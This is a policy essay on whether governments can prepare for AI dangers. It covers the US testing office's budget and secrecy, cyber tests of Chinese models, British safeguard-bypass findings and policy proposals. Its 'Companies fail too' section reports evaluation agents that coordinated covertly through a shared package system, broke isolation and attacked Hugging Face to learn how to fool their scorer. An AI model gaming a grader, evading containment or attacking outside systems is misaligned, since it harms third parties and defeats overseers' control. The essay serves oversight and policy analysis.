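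Secrecy also helped Groves. Gosling thinks it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him. Permanent agencies rarely have that freedom, and giving it to all of them would be dangerous.

Keeping watch requires an organisation to maintain skills and equipment for years while attention is elsewhere. This is the procedural work Wilson described, in which managers cannot see the results. The CDC published a quality manual for its infectious-disease laboratories in 2013 but set no deadline for compliance. The division responsible for the coronavirus laboratory eventually set one of June 2023. The CDC told the inspector general that cost was the main obstacle to an agency-wide quality system.

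FEMA in the 1990s is the only one of the four successes that involved staying ready, and it had floods, storms and earthquakes to practise on every year. The coronavirus laboratory had no such practice. There had been no known cases of SARS, one of the two main diseases the laboratory studied, since 2004.

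## How governments have handled advanced AI so far

The offices that test AI models for governments keep a permanent watch, as the CDC's coronavirus laboratory did. They get far more practice than it did, because companies release new models every few weeks. But they are young and small, and neither the United States nor Britain has spent heavily on them. Their record is therefore better evidence of whether governments can organise to meet a new danger than of what large budgets achieve.

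### An office with three names

The main American office that tests AI models in public is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The office is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and in late 2024 it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. It had its current name by October 2026.

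The office cannot force a company to hand over a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact with the government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Because the office needs companies' goodwill and speaks up for them abroad, it has some reason not to embarrass them, even if its tests are honest.

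### How little money there is

Congress gave the office up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

Almost everyone who has spoken about the budget wants it to be larger. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the office in law and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. That figure is only a limit, and Congress would still have to approve the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the proposal because he said nobody could yet know how much the office needed. He also proposed,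 then withdrew, removing a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers the office would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI, whose models the office might test, has also asked policymakers to give the office more money. This looks much like the politics of flood control, where few people oppose preparation but no politician expects to lose votes by putting it off.

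The table compares the office's budget with other sums in this field and in counterterrorism. The figures come from different years, so the ratios are rough.

| Item | Amount per year | Multiple of CAISSI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | 1 |
| House bill, 2027–2032 | $20 million | 2 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 8 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 10 |
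| FBI counterterrorism | About $3 billion | 300 |
| Defense Department's request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 1,340 |
| Growth in American counterterrorism spending after 2001 | $75 billion | 7,500 |

The Defense Department's figure is mostly for drones and other vehicles, so it overstates what the department spends on AI itself. A closer comparison may be the contracts it signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. That maximum would fund CAISI for twenty years. In June 2026 Trump signed a memo telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported. The memo also told agencies to protect leading models from foreign adversaries. But most of this effort goes into using AI for security rather than preparing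 for the dangers of AI.

A budget as low as CAISI's $10 million would normally be a worrying sign, but it isn't all that the United States spends on AI safety. The National Security Agency (NSA) has its own centre for AI security, with a secret budget. If the NSA spends a great deal on testing, there is less cause for worry, but outsiders can't find out whether it does.

### What the tests have found

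The office has done useful work with this money. Some of the best concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, so governments and companies need to know early what it can do.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published a 21-page report on it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On this evidence, a hacking ability that first appears in an American company's closed model may be free to download about four months later. This estimate is useful for planning defences, but it rests on one model.

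The next assessment was faster. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British offices tested it together and reported on 23 July. One test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) required models to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was running the model's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

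Another test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable models did so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative.

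The offices also place models on a single scale of hacking ability, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than other models' because it depends on the browser test alone.

The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise moves that would set off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately included. Success on it is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company. The offices concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody had given it a way in. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

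The two offices tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, to see what the models could do at their best. They could hardly have done this without the companies' help, so voluntary agreements seem to produce real access. The report on Kimi K3 also came out before the planned release of the weights, early enough to serve as a warning. Its timing doesn't show whether anyone strengthened a network in response, which neither office controls.

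### Testing moves out of sight

In 2026 the American government made much of its AI testing secret. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The agencies also set a threshold, and the government asks developers whose models exceed it for up to 30 days' access before they release the models to selected "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

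A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the pause on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement because foreign states might steal or sabotage American technology, but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible. Its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and outside researchers could build on its findings.

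The office has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all after the reported pause, along with guidance for companies. But the pause does seem to have had an effect, because every model assessment listed since June concerns a Chinese model. American models appear in the Kimi K3 report only for comparison, even though they are the most capable and the ones most American companies use.

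The White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework by its deadline of 1 August. Under the framework, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful models before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

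The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. The government soon released 132 pages, which were shared with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

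The reported reason for the June pause was that officials needed to carry out the order first, which would justify a delay but not permanent silence. The argument for keeping the tests secret is stronger. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to look weaker or stronger than it is. Publishing the general rules, such as how long the government keeps a model or who chooses the trusted partners, carries neither risk. Inspectors already publish summaries of their undercover airport tests without revealing the details.

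Secrecy would matter less if someone independent checked the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Iris Liu, points out that the director of the NSA has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Liu wants research centres that the government already funds to check the standards. These centres, which include the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Niskanen once worked, have secure buildings and expert staff, and take no money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

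Such a check would probably be an improvement, but it would not be fully independent, because the centres depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would have little reason to be lenient with OpenAI but more reason to be lenient with the NSA. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, and a 30-day window leaves little time.

### Who is in charge

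CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was acting as director alongside his main job, and other staff had left too.

Meanwhile the White House became more involved in running the office. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly. In October the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House to report to those two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". In November two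 former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the testing office more attention and money. There is some historical evidence for both views. Witt at FEMA and Groves at the Manhattan Project both benefited from White House support, but politicisation was associated with worse performance in some of the agencies that Resh and Cho studied. A testing office is also useful only if people believe its results.

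The informality seems worse than the move itself. Groves and Witt each had a clear job and were personally responsible for it. By October at least eight officials had some part in testing AI models or coordinating policy on them: the commerce secretary, the head of NIST, Kratsios, Cairncross, Clayton, the treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA. If a dangerous model got through, each could reasonably say that someone else was responsible, as the agencies did after the attempted airliner bombing of 2009. The government could put one of them clearly in charge at almost no cost.

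### Britain's institute

Britain has spent more and changed its approach less. Its government set up a taskforce in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then the institute had a large technical staff and early access to some of the leading companies' models, though it too relied on voluntary agreements.

The institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 models. Its experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, although the safeguards against some dangers had become much harder to bypass. A company might not have volunteered that result about its own product, which is one reason to have a public tester.

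Britain's institute gets about eight times as much money as CAISI, but it has also had steadier management, so comparing the two countries can't show how much the money helped. The joint test of Kimi K3 also suggests that the American staff were still doing similar work. Britain can do little about the dangers it finds. The most capable models come from American companies, so the institute may discover a danger before anyone else and still have to rely on the company or the US government to deal with it.

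### Preparing for accidents

Governments also have to prepare for AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, which had happened at several companies by autumn 2026. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

The technical agencies were more specific. In October CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one where an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the action counts as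 instructed and falls outside the definition. Near-misses have a separate category.

This document is much better than Alyeska's oil-spill plan. It assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points in the systems around them. It recommends drills, and it advises companies to check that their monitoring works and to strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. Three agencies agreed on it, which counts in favour of American coordination. But no company has to follow it. One of the ten practices is to notify the government, which will help only if the government has people who can respond usefully.

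Other guidance has been slower. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May and published the findings on 2 November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying who is responsible for what as work still to be done. Later in November, CAISSI released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Three months is a normal comment period and probably improves the result, but Z.ai and Moonshot released three major models in the two months from mid-June to mid-August 2026.

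Well-funded agencies have had difficulties too. The Associated Press reported that the NSA had an outage in November 2026, which the director of national intelligence attributed to patching flaws that AI had found. AI can now find software flaws very quickly, and organisations are rushing to patch them before attackers use them. Every patch carries a small risk of breaking something. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, an agency that makes 100 patches a year has about a 10% chance of at least one outage. With 1,000 patches, the chance is about 63%.

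An outage of this kind is therefore not clear evidence of incompetence, because an agency that left the flaws alone might have had no outage but a much worse break-in later. However, the explanation is fairly flattering and comes from the official who oversees the intelligence agencies. Judging the NSA fairly would depend on how carefully it tested the repairs beforehand and how quickly it restored its systems.

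## What the argument implies for trusting states with AI

The offices that test AI have such short records that most of the case for or against trusting states rests on how security agencies have handled other dangers. The sceptics' argument from that history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Security bureaucracies often turn large budgets into poor preparation.
2. Bureaucracies of this kind would handle advanced AI.
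3. Handling advanced AI resembles the tasks they do badly.
4. So heavy security spending should not reassure anybody about AI.

The premise about budgets is well supported if "often" means "regularly". Nobody knows the actual failure rate, because most of the famous cases are famous because they went wrong. Estimating it would require a broad sample of security programmes, like the engineers' survey of public projects in Nigeria.

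The argument assumes that the large agencies that fight terrorism would also handle AI, which is only partly true. Companies build the models, and the public offices that test them are more like laboratories than like those agencies. A frightened government might also create a special body with unusual powers, as happened with the atomic bomb. But the National Counterterrorism Center was also a new body created for a new danger, so a new body for AI would not necessarily do better work.

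The most disputed premise is that handling AI resembles what security agencies have done before, but the conclusion can hold without it. If the task is unlike anything they have done, their record and their budgets are both weak evidence in either direction. Anyone reassured by the spending needs a reason to think that handling AI resembles the tasks well-funded agencies do well.

### How closely AI resembles earlier dangers

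In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to look for historical cases that might show how policy-makers would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. MIRI listed six features that would make a case a good analogy:

- The danger becomes serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has very little experience of it.
- A good outcome depends on difficult global coordination.
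- Adequate preparation takes a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

The table summarises how two of the cases compare.

| Feature | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Yes, though financial crises are fairly regular | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
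| Little experience | Only of a crisis on that scale | Partly, since some countries had eliminated smallpox but nobody had eradicated a disease |
| Difficult coordination | Yes, but mostly within one country | Yes, but of a different sort |
| Work in advance | Not established | Some, mostly complete before the campaign |
| Personal incentives | Moderate, mainly reputation | Countries could stop paying for vaccination |
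| Global stakes | Large, but smaller than for AI | Yes, with about 2 million deaths a year in the 1960s |

MIRI thought climate change was a poor analogy for AI. Most of the harm from climate change will fall on poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers have less personal reason to prevent it, and MIRI expected it to do far less damage than AI. Dropping the analogy takes an example away from both sides, because Muehlhauser had listed climate change among the elites' failures and the argument for hope had used it as a danger on which they spend heavily.

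Sinick found the financial crisis more worrying because it hurt many powerful people, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Senior officials had ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator, and some of the risks fell outside every existing agency's responsibility. A commenter on *How well will policymakers handle AGI*, the LessWrong version of the study, added that people were making money while the danger grew, and that the money drew in the technical experts who might have reduced it. Both of the commenter's points apply quite well to AI companies today.

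Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully. Some invented numbers show what a small challenge might look like. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that policy-makers are good enough to handle AI. The observer also thinks that policy-makers that good would have failed to prevent the crisis with probability 0.6, and worse ones with probability 0.8. After the crisis, the chance that they are good enough is:

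(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

A fall from 50% to 43% is worth noticing, but it would take several such cases to justify real pessimism, and the study included few. Sinick's view of the crisis came from one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick also looked briefly at how governments responded to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and found that they may have acted surprisingly fast.

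Another commenter thought nuclear weapons were by far the best analogy for AI. They came from new science, could be developed in secret, gave a large advantage to whoever had them first and could cause a catastrophe. The main difference was that the world was already at war when they were developed. If the analogy is right, it is only partly reassuring, because the American government built the bomb very competently but then had to live with the danger it had created.

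Only two of the six features, difficult coordination and careful work in advance, concern the work of dealing with the danger. Neither covers whether somebody has clear authority or whether mistakes show up in time to fix them, which seem to matter most to how well agencies do that work. Health workers could tell whether the smallpox campaign was succeeding by counting cases, but the people responsible for financial stability had no such count. Asking which parts of the work on AI resemble fighting smallpox or preventing a banking crisis is therefore more useful than comparing AI as a whole to either.

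### Five jobs for a state

A state that wants to handle AI might test models, enforce rules on companies, protect models from theft, respond to incidents or run a national project. It could be good at some of these and very bad at others.

Testing AI models is probably the most tractable task for governments. Companies release models often, and testers get results within days and can later compare their predictions with how people use the models. Government weather forecasters, whom a reader of *Elites and AI* cited as an example of good public work, benefit from similar regular correction. The American and British testing offices have already done useful tests on modest budgets. The hard part is that a model may behave differently outside the test.

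Enforcing rules is harder. A regulator would have only a few large developers to watch, but it would need to know whether they are telling the truth. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This leaves out government testers, but they depend on companies giving them access voluntarily. Blinder's list of causes of the financial crisis includes the dreadful performance of the rating agencies, which the sellers of securities chose and paid. A state could avoid this mistake by choosing the AI assessors itself, which takes less technical skill than doing the assessments.

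A state would still have to act on what its AI systems found. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions a tax department that used machine learning to look for fake companies. The system found some, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for handling the warnings.

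States have advantages in preventing theft. They know more than companies about foreign spies, and they can vet staff and prosecute thieves. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Defenders also have to succeed every time. If spies make 200 attempts a year and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Mock break-ins would show some weaknesses, as they do at nuclear sites, but guarding can't protect a model that anyone can download.

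Responding to incidents looks difficult because the state depends on others to notice them. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. That is soon enough for officials to learn from it, but AI agents can do a lot of damage in that time. More encouragingly, small incidents may be common enough to give responders regular practice, as ordinary storms and floods did for FEMA in the 1990s.

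A national project to build advanced AI is the job that most resembles the famous successes, because a government could probably hire the experts, give one person authority and fund several approaches at once. But tests can show whether a bomb explodes or a vaccine works, whereas an AI project could produce a very capable system without anybody being sure that it was safe. The Manhattan Project also saved time by building full-scale plants first and fixing the breakdowns later, which would be frightening with a system that might escape.

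One reason to favour a national project is that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster. If five companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project with the same 5% chance would be much safer. But if the project made rival countries hurry, and the race raised the total risk to 25%, the risk would be slightly higher than with the five companies.

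### Companies fail too

Evidence that states are unreliable does not show that anyone else is better. If states do not take charge of AI, it will mostly be left to companies, and one of the richest of them lost control of its own agents in July 2026.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Some of their tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack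 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system, which they wrongly believed would check how they had got their answers. They were not looking for the answers themselves, because they had already worked out how to produce them. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but given them all the same software system, so one weakness in it undid the separation for more than a thousand of them.

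Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. It later accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

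OpenAI had money and technical experts, and its staff surely knew that an agent might cheat on a test, but it lacked a monitoring system that alerted the right people in time. Many of the government failures had much the same fault, and in OpenAI's case civil service rules or a stingy legislature cannot be blamed. The incident also affects the case for government testing, because it began in a safety evaluation, where the models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. A government that tests dangerous models also has to contain them, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do this better than OpenAI did.

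One bad incident can't show that companies are worse than states, just as a list of government failures can't show that states are worse than companies. OpenAI also explained itself faster than governments often do. Its 37-page report and METR's 91-page report both came out on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The inspector general's report on the CDC's faulty test took more than three years.

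The inspector general did not need the CDC's permission, however. Governments are slow, but they can create investigators who don't have to worry about being invited back. METR investigated at the invitation of OpenAI, which set the dates it could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. METR took no payment and said that its report disclosed any important removals. It also admitted that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators had affected some drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

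It would be a mistake to treat this as a contest in which the winner does everything. Suppose a company would contain a dangerous model 60% of the time and a government agency doing the same job would manage only 50%. The company should do the job. But if the agency checks the company's work and catches half of its failures, the two together succeed 80% of the time:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

So a mediocre agency can be worth having as a check even when it would be a bad replacement. But it needs its own way of finding out what is happening. In July, an agency that relied on OpenAI's monitoring would have learned of the attack no sooner than OpenAI did. The company might also take less care if it expected the agency to catch its mistakes, which was one of Sagan's worries about extra guards.

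### Will and self-preservation

Perhaps states are able to prepare for AI but have not decided to. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Congress had done little to restrain the industry and that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of AI companies. If politicians do not want much oversight, the American testing office's small budget and frequent leadership changes are better evidence of what they want than of what a government agency can do.

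This objection is right about the present. The sceptics' argument concerns states that spend heavily and prepare badly, and the United States has not yet spent heavily on the dangers of AI, at least in public. The objection is weaker as a reason for optimism. The US government had plenty of political will both after the attacks of 2001, when it built a muddled counterterrorism system, and in the spring of 2020, when it began the effort that produced a fast vaccine. Political will seems necessary for good preparation, but it isn't enough to predict which of these results to expect. Either way, a person deciding today whether to rely on a state has no preparation to rely on.

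Fear for their own lives does not always lead leaders to make good decisions, so they may handle AI badly even though it could kill them too. In a brief look at the Cuban missile crisis, Sinick found many poor decisions by leaders who had every reason to avoid a nuclear war. He thought that if the chance of war was even 1%, their conduct was evidence against elites handling AI well. But there was no war, and he warned against taking such a shallow investigation too seriously.

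Self-preservation also motivates only leaders who believe in the danger. Sinick pointed out that people who think the risk is large may act because nobody else will, while those who think it is small may agree that somebody should do something but do nothing themselves. A selfish leader who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the chance of losing a race to a rival at 50% could still choose to race.

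### A state that is too capable

Bullock and colleagues give a reason to fear competence in a state as well as hope for it. They borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect people's rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain. Bullock and colleagues think that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

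The path to despotism begins with AI making monitoring easier. At present, someone usually has to watch a camera's recording after a crime, but an AI system could watch every camera all the time. Governments could then enforce laws whose writers assumed that officials would often overlook violations. In 2022, for example, American regulators had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software because it rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do when a junction is empty. Most people would consider it draconian to hold every human driver to the same standard.

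AI could also replace many of the officials who carry out a government's orders. Bullock and colleagues expect this to concentrate control among very few people unless someone deliberately designs the system to prevent it. Officials can refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, and a government with obedient AI agents would have fewer people who could do either.

*Position* (2026), an article proposing a tax on the use of AI, adds that governments may lose interest in their citizens if most of their revenue comes from AI rather than from workers. It compares them to states that depend on oil revenue, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens. Those two countries suggest instead that a government that does not need its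 citizens' taxes may treat them fairly well but give them little say in how they are governed.

Two papers differ on whether AI would help despotic states last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that advanced AI could let regimes entrench themselves for an extremely long time, though it adds that better surveillance could also help stop terrorists and people plotting a coup. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the technology spreads easily, hackers can attack from far away, and secret police can't punish an AI system or appeal to its sense of honour. Both could be partly right, but a regime that feels insecure is not necessarily milder.

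These are forecasts about technology that does not exist yet, and the evidence for them is mostly analogy. They still matter because a state's failure to prepare for disasters does not protect anyone from tyranny. A government might easily be good at watching its citizens and bad at preparing for rare disasters, since surveillance gives it far more feedback and practice. Bullock and colleagues recommend using technology that protects privacy, keeping people in charge of important decisions, and letting outsiders inspect how official AI systems work. They do not conclude that states should stay weak.

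### Should governments use AI to keep up?

If AI makes companies much faster and better informed, a government that doesn't use it may be unable to supervise them. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, therefore argues that the American government should adopt AI steadily and soon. Her evidence was that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and that public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the government as a whole.

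These figures date from no later than early 2025, and the gap may have changed since. They also measure effort rather than results, and the tax department's experience shows that an agency can buy AI without getting better at anything.

Vaintrob gives three reasons to adopt AI sooner. Agencies could respond better to fast-moving dangers. Elected institutions would keep some power relative to the companies and to whichever part of government uses AI most. And an agency that starts now can learn gradually, whereas one that waits may adopt AI in a panic after a crisis, with less testing and less bargaining power. The last reason is the most persuasive, since hurried growth caused trouble for guard forces and intelligence agencies after 2001. Bullock writes in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that governments that move too slowly will let criminals outpace them, while those that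 move too fast may allow harmful surveillance. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan*, slow governments will by default break up or retreat to a few core tasks.

One objection is that a government that relies on AI will depend on the companies that supply it. Vaintrob warns that suppliers could use their position to escape oversight, that whoever controls a government's AI systems could influence its decisions, and that rival countries might respond by automating recklessly. An agency would also find it awkward to punish a company whose product it needs for its daily work.

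Dependence on one supplier also creates a risk of common-cause failure. Suppose 20 agencies each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems are different and fail independently, one agency fails every five days on average, and the others can usually help. If all 20 use the same model, they may go months without a failure and then all fail on the same day. The average number of failures is the same, but a state can cope much more easily when they are spread out.

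METR's investigation had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study and only a few people, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. An overseer without AI would have understood very little of what happened. But METR relied on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, for both the evidence and roughly $400,000 worth of free AI access.

Vaintrob sensibly recommends that agencies hire technical staff, test AI systems themselves, separate the people who buy AI from those who regulate it, and keep trained people who can take over if it fails. But most of this is unglamorous upkeep that agencies tend to neglect, and a state that could be relied on to do it all would already be fairly competent. In case the state isn't competent, she also suggests building up independent auditors and institutions in other countries, and having teams of experts ready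 to join the government in an emergency.

### Four policies

People who think states can enforce simple rules but will struggle with technical work tend to favour rules that require outside audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but not to hire auditors. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state implements the law to affect AI policy well beyond California. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they would not depend on the companies they judge.

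Auditors need access as well as independence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's report, suggested making this access mandatory after serious incidents, as it is for the American board that investigates air crashes. The state would have to do fairly little, mainly define a serious incident and punish companies that refused access.

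People usually want a stronger public evaluator if they think the real problem is a lack of will. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Testing is the job that best suits a state, so spending more on it is reasonable. But a larger budget alone would not give the American testing office a permanent leader or the power to demand a model for testing. If the office found a danger, someone would also need the authority to stop the release.

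Supporters of state control disagree about what the state should control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not want to leave it to oligarchs. Nationalisation would require the government to run a large technical project safely. It would also give the state direct control of AI, which is what worries people who fear a despotic state.

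A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

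Under voluntary testing, a company can release its model while officials are still arguing about who should examine it, whereas the bill would make the company wait for approval. A disorganised department would therefore cause delay more often than danger, though it might also approve models carelessly to clear a backlog. Delay would do harm if it postponed medical advances from AI, and the bill could not stop developers in other countries. The department would also have to recognise a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, ideally before it is finished.

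In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues for less state involvement. He observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control, always on similar grounds of safety, security or jobs. That is a good reason to examine such calls carefully, but some of them were right, and few people would want private companies to control nuclear weapons. His position suits people who fear a powerful state more than a careless company. It would leave outsiders in the position Hugging Face was in last July, when it found the attack against it before the company responsible knew.
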